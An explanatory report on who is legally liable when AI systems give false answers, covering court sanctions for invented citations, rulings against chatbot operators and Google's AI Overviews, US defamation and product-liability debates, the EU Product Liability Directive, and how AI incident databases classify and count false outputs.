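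Courts do not require a false citation to have changed the result in order to penalize a lawyer. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that these errors waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on invented opinions.

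Penalties vary widely and seem to depend a good deal on how the lawyer behaves afterwards. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* adds that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

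### Deloitte's refund

Consultants have faced a similar problem without going to court. In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of the roughly A$440,000 that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid it for a report on the computer system behind automatic welfare penalties. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

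A corrected version removed the false references and disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. If so, the errors did not affect the report's conclusions. They still mattered to a client that had paid for reliable research, because a reader who finds one invented source has good reason to doubt the others.

### How far the rule extends

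The Canadian and German rulings, the sanctions and the refund all follow the rule that whoever adopts an AI answer as their own is responsible for it. Air Canada adopted its chatbot's answers by putting the chatbot on its website, and the lawyers in *Mata* adopted ChatGPT's answers by filing them in court. The rule is less settled when the business warned its customers, when the customer should have known better, or when a supplier caused the error.

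A warning helps a business more when liability depends on how careful it was, as in Hangzhou, than when liability depends on whether a statement misleads people. Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would also look at the doctors' accurate profiles on its website. The Hamm judges answered that many consumers trust computers more than people. They cited no evidence for this, and it may be less true of chatbots than of calculators. The company's argument was still weak, because a business that invites questions about its doctors cannot reasonably expect people to ignore the answers.

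None of these rulings decides what happens when a business puts a clear warning next to a specific false answer. A warning such as "check our refund page before you book" might make it unreasonable for a customer to rely on the chatbot alone, though a line of small print under every conversation probably would not.

A customer's own conduct can matter more. Moffatt could have clicked the link and found the correct policy, but the false answer was plausible and Moffatt had no reason to doubt it. The customer who talked a UK shop's chatbot into an 80% discount is in a much weaker position. Hinojosa adds that the ordering system rejected the discount code, and the customer then paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The shop refunded the deposit.

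Hinojosa discusses that case under the law of apparent authority, which can bind a business to a promise its agent had no permission to make if the other side reasonably believed the agent had permission. Few people would believe that a shop had authorised an 80% discount reached after an hour of haggling, and the rejected code was a further warning. The Hamm court did not decide whether a business is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions, because the questions about the two doctors were neutral.

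Blaming a supplier has not worked as a defence so far. Aesthetify said an outside IT firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own web pages, which contained no false claims about the doctors. The court held that German law makes a company responsible for its contractors in such cases. It added that a careful business would have expected this question and tested the answer before launch. Under a negligence test like the one in *Moffatt*, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and received false assurances from the supplier would have a better defence.

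Professionals cannot safely rely on a supplier's reputation either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found false answers 17% to 33% of the time in specialist legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

### How contracts move the cost

A business that has to compensate its customers can try to recover the money from the chatbot's supplier. Their contract might include a warranty, which is a promise about how the product will perform, or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover losses from other people's claims. These terms affect only the two companies, so a customer can still claim from the business that gave the answer without knowing who built the chatbot.

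How much a business can recover from its chatbot supplier depends on the contract and the source of the error. Suppose a retailer pays a supplier €20,000 a year for a chatbot, and the chatbot gives 2,000 customers the wrong refund deadline. Each customer loses €30, so the retailer owes them €60,000. If the contract has an indemnity for false answers but caps it at one year's fees, the retailer recovers €20,000 and bears the other €40,000. If the chatbot took the deadline from an old document that the retailer had uploaded, the supplier may owe nothing.

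A useful contract would therefore require both companies to keep conversation records so they can trace the source of an error. But many suppliers exclude all liability for inaccurate output, and a small shop has little power to negotiate. Even if Aesthetify's IT firm repaid its legal costs under an indemnity, the court's order would still bind Aesthetify.

### Who had to be told

None of these events clearly triggered a duty to notify an AI regulator:

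| Event | Duty that did apply | Why an AI reporting duty probably did not |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's refund answer | Reasonable care towards the customer | Canada had no such duty in force |
| Aesthetify's false titles | Not to mislead consumers | The EU's duties had not begun in April 2025, and no patient was known to have suffered harm |
| The invented campus in Hangzhou | Reasonable care, which the company had taken | China has a reporting mandate, but one user's small loss is an unlikely trigger |
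| Invented citations in US courts | Honesty towards the court | California's and New York's laws cover only catastrophic risks and certain dangerous model behaviour |
| Deloitte's invented references | The contract with the department | Australia had no general duty to report AI incidents |

The New Mexico case is the hardest to dismiss. If a lawyer in the EU filed testimony invented by a general chatbot today, and the court relied on it and kept someone in prison, the chatbot would fall outside Article 73 because the AI Act's high-risk category for the justice system covers tools meant for courts. The Commission's draft guidance would also exclude some user errors. The model's developer might have to report the event under Article 55 as an infringement of fundamental rights, but only if it learned of the event.

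Courts and professional bodies have dealt with these errors through filing rules and orders to pay costs. One US state's court rules now require anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities it cites exist, according to UNC Law Library. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer who had used invented citations had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator. In the Netherlands, a court ordered a claimant who had filed unchecked AI-drafted documents to pay the other side's full legal costs, an order that HAN's *Casus consumentenrecht* describes as unusual.

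The letters in *Mata* came closest to an incident report, because they told the client and the judges about the false opinions. The Hamm court barred Aesthetify from repeating the false claims but did not require it to contact people who used the chatbot before April 2025, so a patient who chose the clinic because of a false answer may never find out.

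## Court rulings on the companies that build the models

German courts have mostly treated a general AI system's answers as its operator's own statements, even though no company can check them all in advance. In the US, where defamation plaintiffs must usually prove fault, OpenAI won the first case against a developer to reach judgment.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing group, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. An AI Overview, a summary written by Google's language model, appeared above the ordinary results. It began with "yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, and linked it to companies accused of luring people into subscriptions. According to the summary, the publisher also often changed its name and kept demanding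 money from customers who had already paid. The first cited source, a law firm's warning about other companies, did not mention the publisher.

The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews no longer contained the accusations and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

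On 28 May the Munich Regional Court granted most of the interim injunction that the publisher and a subsidiary had requested. German law distinguishes between a direct interferer, who causes the harm, and an indirect one, who only contributes to it. Under a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, a search engine is an indirect interferer for the pages it links to, and has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google claimed the same protection for its overviews.

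The judges in LG München I declined to treat Google's AI overview like ordinary search results. The overview answered the query in its own words and under its own headings, and it contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could have discovered this by comparing the overview with those pages, whereas a search engine operator can't check the accuracy of every website it lists. The judges added that people need search engines to use the internet but can manage without AI summaries.

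The judges also saw a gap in legal protection. The publisher could not sue the law firm, which had never written about it. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for an invented accusation that took some effort to disprove. This argument is convincing for invented claims but weaker for a summary that faithfully repeats a false web page, because the victim can sue whoever runs the page. The judges went further than the argument required by also holding Google responsible for accusations that might have come from customer reviews, because the overview had reworded them.

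Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which can be unlawful on its own if people can understand it without reading the article inside. They noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so the ruling does not settle whether a prominent warning would change the outcome.

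Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, which is not limited to Germany. The order does not require proof of fault. It awards no damages because the publisher had asked only for an injunction. Google had already changed the text, but the judges thought the accusations might return because Google had not signed an undertaking and its system might generate them again.

Two of the publisher's requests failed. One concerned a claim about its work with a debt collector. The publisher had not shown that the claim was false, and the judges thought it too mild to require Google to prove it true. The other concerned an accusation that appeared in neither overview, though readers might infer it. The judges held that an implied claim is unlawful only if it is a claim of fact and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. Misleading outputs that contain no false sentence will therefore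 be much harder to challenge in this way.

The judges also considered the EU AI Act and found that it only allowed the publisher to complain to a market surveillance authority. Damage to reputation is not one of the four harms that trigger reporting under the Act, so Google would probably not have had to report the false overview even if its search engine were a high-risk system.

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal, and no appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December. Under German law, appeals in interim proceedings can go no further than the higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice could therefore consider the question only after a full trial or in another case, such as the dispute over Aesthetify's chatbot.

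### Hamburg, Berlin and Frankfurt

The Hamburg Regional Court had reached a similar result eight months earlier. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. Grok claimed that Campact, a campaigning association, got much of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and xAI offered no evidence to the contrary.

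The judges in LG Hamburg (2025) dealt with the role of AI in three short paragraphs. They held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on the Grok account. They also thought users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. The order carries the same maximum fine as the one in Munich but is a weaker precedent, because xAI did not contest the facts and the court held no hearing. Grok had also posted the claim publicly, so the order does not settle who is liable for a false statement in a private chat.

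Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's claims against Google. Google's AI texts had listed cheap imitations of the company's perfumes and linked to their sellers. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks and competing unfairly. The judges held in LG Berlin II (2026) that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising, because users see the AI text as a new format for search results.

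SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, argues that they do not necessarily contradict each other. The Berlin texts largely matched the search results, while the Munich overview added accusations that were not in its sources. This difference helps reconcile the outcomes more than the courts' reasoning. The Berlin judges thought users would recognise an AI text as a summary of other people's content even if it did not refer to its sources, and that Google had no decisive influence on its content. The Munich judges thought users would take an overview as a complete answer, and that only Google could influence the algorithms behind it.

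Another law firm, Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that treating every AI answer as the company's own could lead to overly restrictive moderation. It also cites an EU code on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat developers as having authored everything their models produce. But transparency rules do not determine who is liable for a false accusation. The Berlin ruling doesn't either, because the perfume company did not complain that the lists were false.

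Google also won a case in Frankfurt in September 2025 over an AI Overview about penis-enlargement surgery. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that a group of doctors challenged the overview under competition law. The judges accepted that a false overview could unfairly obstruct a competitor, especially on a medical topic, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. They dismissed the claim because they found that this overview was not false.

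In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno sees the Munich, Hamburg, Frankfurt and Hamm rulings as converging on one principle. They do point the same way, but only the Munich judges ordered the operator of a general AI system to stop making false claims that the operator had defended in court. The Hamm ruling was against a clinic that answered questions about its own doctors.

### Defamation claims in the United States

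In US law, a defamation claim normally requires a false statement of fact about the claimant, communicated to someone else with some degree of fault. A private person must usually prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, was the claimant in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary it produced described the suit as accusing Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation, although the suit had nothing to do with him. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that this was false, and he never published it.

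Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Her first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. Riehl had received a reply that ChatGPT could not open the link he gave it, OpenAI warned users about false answers, and he did not believe what he read. Cason did not reject the claim on the ground that only one person had read the answer.

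Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable developer, and Cason refused to infer negligence just because ChatGPT can make mistakes. She treated him as a public figure and found no actual malice. He conceded that he had lost nothing, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

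Each of these grounds would have been enough for OpenAI to win, so the ruling is stronger than if it had rested on the warnings alone. But the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. Cason did not have to decide what happens when a reader believes the answer and a private person loses money as a result.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely claimed that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He alleged that he had complained to Meta months earlier and that the false statements continued. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. The court therefore never ruled on publication, fault, warnings or damages.

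Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI described him as a child rapist and that its Bard chatbot linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. Google argued that he had provoked the answers and had not identified anyone they misled.

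On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. At that stage a judge asks only whether the claimant could win if the alleged facts were true, so she did not decide whether Google was at fault or owed damages. One of Starbuck's theories is that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, a claim he bases on what he says the chatbot told him.

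Adams called this theory sensational but would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) identifies it as a way of proving actual malice. It is a poor one, because a chatbot that invents crimes can also invent an explanation for the accusations. Google's internal records would be much better evidence, and the ruling gives Starbuck a chance to ask for them.

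*Wolf River Electric v. Google* could test what *Walters* left open. Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely claimed the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. He had sued other solar companies. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim, and it is seeking more than $100 million. If a court treats Wolf River as a private figure, it would need to prove only negligence to establish fault. By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on whether Google was negligent, whether its warnings mattered or how much the false claim had cost the company.

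### Why notice matters

A developer that learns of a specific falsehood and lets it continue is in a worse legal position than one that never knew. Under US law, a clear and well-supported complaint can help prove actual malice, because the developer can no longer say it had no reason to doubt the answer. This could matter a great deal for Starbuck, who says he contacted Google about Bard's answers in 2023. Walters had made no such complaint before he sued.

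The Munich judges considered requiring a company to check an overview only after a complaint. They left the question open because the publisher had complained both by email and through Google's form. But they would not limit the duty to obvious violations, so a company that receives a plausible complaint would have to compare the overview with its sources. Grünecker expects this duty to matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an overview is. That may be right, since a company can set up a complaints team more easily than it can prevent every false answer.

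It is less clear which later outputs one complaint covers. If someone reports that a chatbot has called him an embezzler, the developer knows about that claim but may not know that the next version of the model will accuse him of fraud. Starbuck complained about Bard and now also objects to answers from Gemma, a different Google model. A court could reasonably expect Google to test its other models for the same accusation, but hardly for every possible accusation against him.

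Reporting deadlines, by contrast, usually start when a company learns of the harm or of its system's part in it. Suppose a pharmacist tells a developer on 1 March that its chatbot gives a dangerous dose of a painkiller. A user takes that dose on 10 March and dies, and the family informs the developer on 20 March. For liability, the developer knew of the danger nine days before the death. Under the EU's Code of Practice, its ten days to report the death begin on 20 March, when it learns that its model was involved.

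Both rules can give a company a reason to avoid learning about problems. An email address that rejects complaints delays awareness, and so does a form that asks for more information three weeks later. The Munich judges counted the publisher's email as notice even though Google had refused to process it. Reporting laws would benefit from an equally strict approach, like the FDA's rule that a medical-device manufacturer is aware of a problem once any of its employees is.

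### Whether an answer is a product or speech

Defamation law protects reputations, so it does not help someone injured by following false advice. In 2026 a Florida pastor sued over medical advice from ChatGPT. Cases like this raise the question of whether an AI answer is a product or speech. The distinction matters because in many US states a manufacturer is liable for some product defects even if it was careful, but courts are reluctant to hold publishers liable for mistaken ideas.

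The closest older case favours developers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. But the judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

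A chatbot's essay about the history of painkillers resembles a book, but a dose it calculates from the user's weight and age resembles a reading from an instrument, and nobody had written that answer before the user asked. *Winter* also concerned a publisher that printed someone else's work, while an AI developer designs and trains the system that produces the answer.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot app for her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The distinction between design and ideas is harder to apply to a wrong dose than to missing age checks, because the defect is in the words.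 A claimant could argue that the developer should have made the chatbot refuse questions about doses or look them up in a reliable source.

### The arguments over Section 230

Section 230 is a 1996 US law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a lie on a social network, the victim can normally sue the user but not the network. The law does not protect anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

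Developers can argue that a model only rearranges what other people have written, in response to a user's question. They can point to *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, in which a Google search preview placed a man's name next to the words "indecency with a child". The preview had combined text from two unrelated court cases on the same page. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that Section 230 protected Google, because the words came from someone else's website and Google had only shortened and displayed them.

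An AI Overview that accurately quoted a web page would have a fairly good claim to the same protection. Developers can also argue that without Section 230, they might block useful answers about real people because they fear lawsuits.

The argument against protection is that a language model writes new sentences. No website had accused Walters of embezzlement, so there was no other provider of that information. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who sponsored the law, have argued that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though the Court did not decide the point.

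The case against Section 230 protection is stronger for claims the model invents. If the law covered them, the victim would often have nobody to sue, which is much the same reasoning as in Munich. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in *Walters*, so the ruling gives no guidance on whether it applies.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU law is clearer on software. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

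A developer can be liable even when its model is inside another company's product, because the directive also covers the makers of defective components. If a pharmacy's app gives a dangerous answer because of the model it runs on, an injured customer could claim from both companies without knowing which of them had been careless.

The directive covers only certain kinds of harm:

| What a false answer or faulty AI agent causes | Covered by the directive? |
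|---|---|
| A reader dies after taking the wrong dose of a painkiller | Yes, if the software was defective |
| A user develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, if the software was defective |
| An AI agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if the software was defective and the loss has a cost |
| An AI agent deletes records that a firm uses only for business | No |
| A tenant misses a deadline and loses a €3,000 claim | No, because this is purely financial loss |
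| A chatbot falsely calls a man a murderer | Not for the damage to his reputation |

It therefore leaves out most of the false answers that have led to court rulings so far, including the one about Air Canada's refund policy. National law can still provide a remedy for them.

Even when a false answer causes physical harm, it may not count as a defect. The directive's recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the older law to an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

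The software is probably best treated as the product, and a dangerous answer as a failure of that product, because a chatbot's main function is to produce answers. A developer could argue that a false dose is also just information, but a chatbot differs from a newspaper, which does not produce its own advice. Until a court decides, claimants will have a stronger case against software sold for calculating doses than against a general assistant.

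A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings are relevant, but according to the recitals, they alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may therefore help a developer less than it helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

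Suppose a patient's family has a screenshot of a dangerous answer but can't explain why the model gave it. They could ask for the stored conversation and the developer's test results. If the developer had deleted the conversation under its normal rules, a court would have to decide whether the deletion counted as a failure to disclose. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the patient had taken the dose before asking the question.

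### Harm that never leads to a ruling

A settlement usually prevents a court from weighing the evidence or deciding the legal question. Starbuck's settlement with Meta ended a case that could have tested what a developer must do after a complaint. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether a design defect had caused the boy's death. Companies have good reason to settle the cases they are most likely to lose, so the remaining rulings may make developers look more careful than they are.

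Other cases never begin because the people who could sue do not know about the AI's answer. The Munich publisher could save copies of the overviews, but a job applicant cannot see what a chatbot tells an employer about her. Someone who follows false medical advice may die without telling anyone where it came from.

People also need a reason to sue. Walters and Starbuck were public figures, and Wolf River says it lost valuable contracts. Few users would sue a large developer over €30, so the number of rulings cannot show how often false answers cause harm. Each ruling also depends on a few answers that someone happened to save.

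## What incident databases record and how they classify false outputs

A news article or a public submission can be enough for a false output to enter an incident database, whereas a court ruling requires someone with a reason to sue. Three of the best-known databases cover all kinds of AI failures. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit collection, began in November 2020, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers cases automatically from the news. The AIAAIC Repository, which also covers algorithms and automation, started in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*.

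### Three definitions of an incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The OECD's definition requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm.

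| | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a near miss count? | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm | No, it is a hazard | Yes |
| Is an allegation enough? | Yes | Not by definition, but often in practice | Apparently |
| Must the event be public? | In practice | In practice, for the monitor | Yes, by definition |

In Atherton and McGregor's example of a near miss, a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. If a robot detects its own fault and shuts down, there is usually no near miss, because a built-in safeguard worked.

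This distinction is hard to apply to false outputs, because the AIID's concept of an AI system can include human operators and the workflow around the software. In the earlier example, a nurse noticed that an AI summary had left out a patient's allergy. The omission was a near miss if the nurse happened to remember the allergy, but if the hospital required nurses to check every summary, an editor could treat the check as a safeguard and leave the case out.

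Most false answers would not qualify as incidents. Atherton and McGregor treat an incorrect answer that nobody relied on as a product error or an "issue", the AIID's category for harm that has not yet occurred or come to light. An invented citation in a chatbot's private draft is not yet an incident, but it becomes one when a lawyer files it in court. The harm can be modest, and a filing that the lawyer later corrected may still count, but ordinary inconvenience does not. The toilet-paper agent's wrong answer would probably not qualify, because the company corrected it and nobody is known to have lost money.

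An AIID record can describe an alleged harm without establishing that it occurred. Editors could add Robby Starbuck's accusations against Google now, before any court rules on them, as long as they describe them as alleged. The OECD's stricter definition makes less difference than it seems to, because the OECD does not independently verify the news articles behind its records, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AIAAIC also seems to include unproven cases, though the evidence is indirect. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 of its privacy and ethics cases, including some that governments were still investigating or that had only drawn public criticism.

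All three databases depend on incidents being made public, although only AIAAIC includes this in its definition. ChatGPT's false story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his sons appeared in a private conversation, so no database could have recorded it until someone made it public.

### The OECD's grades and reporting framework

The OECD grades events by the harm they cause or could cause. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A serious incident, in Globaia's summary of the OECD's terms, leads to much the same four harms as in the AI Act. The differences are that a violation of rights must be serious and that serious harm to communities also counts. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community and tests or exceeds its capacity to cope. By these definitions, the allergy omission that the nurse caught is a hazard, Jake Moffatt's lost Air Canada refund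 is arguably an incident, and a death from a wrong painkiller dose is a serious incident.

In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, intended as a benchmark for different countries and sectors. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a report covers how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. The person filing the report states whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can select overreliance, intentional misuse or human error. They can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system, and specify which groups were affected, such as children or businesses.

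The option to select overreliance is particularly useful for false outputs, which usually do harm only when someone believes them. A report could record both that a chatbot gave a wrong dose and that the reader trusted it too readily. But the OECD is still developing a way for people to submit reports. For now, a language model fills in some of the criteria from the three top-ranked news articles about each event, so the record is mostly limited to what journalists found out.

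### One false answer in four taxonomies

Databases sort incidents using sets of categories called taxonomies. The Air Canada case, in which a chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, shows how much the main taxonomies differ.

CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm involves observable injury, loss or damage. Coders also record whether the harm has occurred or might still occur. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that caused the error. Each label is marked "known" or "potential" to show how certain it is.

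The other two taxonomies come from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The causal taxonomy covers what caused the problem (a human, an AI or something else), whether the outcome was intended, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 narrower types.

| Taxonomy | Probable classification of Air Canada's answer | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
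| CSET | Tangible harm that occurred: a financial loss | Air Canada, in an early version that recorded the responsible party |
| GMF | Answering customers' questions; technology and fault uncertain | A technical fault, not a company |
| MIT causal | AI, unintentional, after deployment | "AI" |
| MIT domain | False or misleading information | None |

The GMF entry would be largely guesswork, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Outsiders also lack this information about most commercial chatbots. GMF is more useful to an engineer with access to the system than to an editor who has only a news article.

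The label "AI" in the causal taxonomy describes what produced the error. This is compatible with the tribunal's ruling, which decided who had to pay and rejected the idea that a chatbot could be responsible for itself. Using the number of incidents with that label to estimate how rarely companies were at fault would therefore be badly misleading.

The early CSET version comes closer to legal responsibility. The AI Incident Database page on that version defines the responsible party as the one with operational control over the system, or over whoever had that control. Air Canada clearly fits this definition, but it is harder to apply when a shop runs a chatbot that another firm built on a third firm's model.

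Outside its taxonomies, the AIID has separate fields for the developer, the deployer and the people harmed. Air Canada would be the deployer in its chatbot case. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer the developer from a tool's popularity or style, so that field often has to stay general. They define a deployer as anyone who intentionally used the system, which includes attackers and the lawyers who filed ChatGPT's invented citations. In one case, the AIID listed hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they had exploited. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore replaced the database's deployer labels with their own, using the AI Act's narrower definition.

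### How many incidents concern false information

Incident totals depend on the database and the date. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in AIAAIC in September 2024. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,200 incidents in the AIID on 13 October 2025, supported by 5,300 reports. The AIID had 6,173 reports by 14 May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the director of the organisation behind the database. Reports outnumber incidents because several articles often describe the same event.

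The largest count comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who merged all three databases using records from early September 2026. They removed entries from the OECD's monitor in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed, and identified 9,001 separate incidents since January 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor.

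False or misleading information accounts for roughly 9% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' US securities filings. This estimate is based on their observation that such incidents were about as common as harms to society at large, such as disinformation, of which there were 169. The share in the whole dataset could be quite different, because the matched sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet and whose best-known product is a chatbot.

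The change in this share is harder to measure because Allmendinger and colleagues group false information with security weaknesses and unreliable performance as "system failures". In the matched sample, these rose from 92 in 2016–19 (23 a year) to 378 in 2024–26 (about 140 a year). Among failures of a kind that companies had disclosed as a risk, all 36 in the earlier period involved Tesla, while 165 of the 307 in the later period involved Alphabet. This suggests a shift from car crashes towards search engines and chatbots, so false answers have probably become a larger share of recorded failures.

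The figure also depends on how coders classify borderline cases. A death after a search summary gave the wrong painkiller dose could be coded as false information, overreliance or lack of robustness, which are separate risk types in the MIT taxonomy. A researcher who searched only for false information would miss the death if the coder had chosen either of the other two.

Deliberate fakes are a separate and larger group. Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025, about a quarter of all incidents in the database as of October 2025. The monthly count stayed near zero through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. The MIT taxonomy has a separate type for fraud and manipulation, which covers a scammer's fake video even though the video also misleads people. A news story about the growth of AI "misinformation" may therefore reflect deliberate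 deception using AI more than wrong answers from AI systems.

### How well classifiers agree

Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify every incident and compared its labels with a human coder's on 100 of them. Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Researchers usually measure agreement with this statistic, which is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

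They also had a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, classify a tenth of the incidents independently, and repeated the comparison three times:

| What the two models had to identify | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| Provider | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where in the system or society the harm arose | 0.73–0.80 |
| Deployer | 0.66–0.84 |

The models agreed well on the type of harm but less consistently on who had deployed the system. These scores may make the method look more reliable than it is, since two models from the same company following the same instructions could easily make the same mistakes. The comparison with a human is better evidence, though it involved only one person.

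There is much less evidence on agreement between people. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers tested new categories for AIAAIC. They classified the same cases, looked for disagreements and revised the definitions week after week to increase consensus. They clearly disagreed often enough to need this process, but agreement among people who wrote the categories together would not show how well others could apply them.

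The AIID offers several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Of 100 incidents classified under the early CSET version, 41 had caused harm and 15 were near misses, but it was unclear or unknown which the other 44 were. According to the AIID, the database now also carries MIT labels generated by software.

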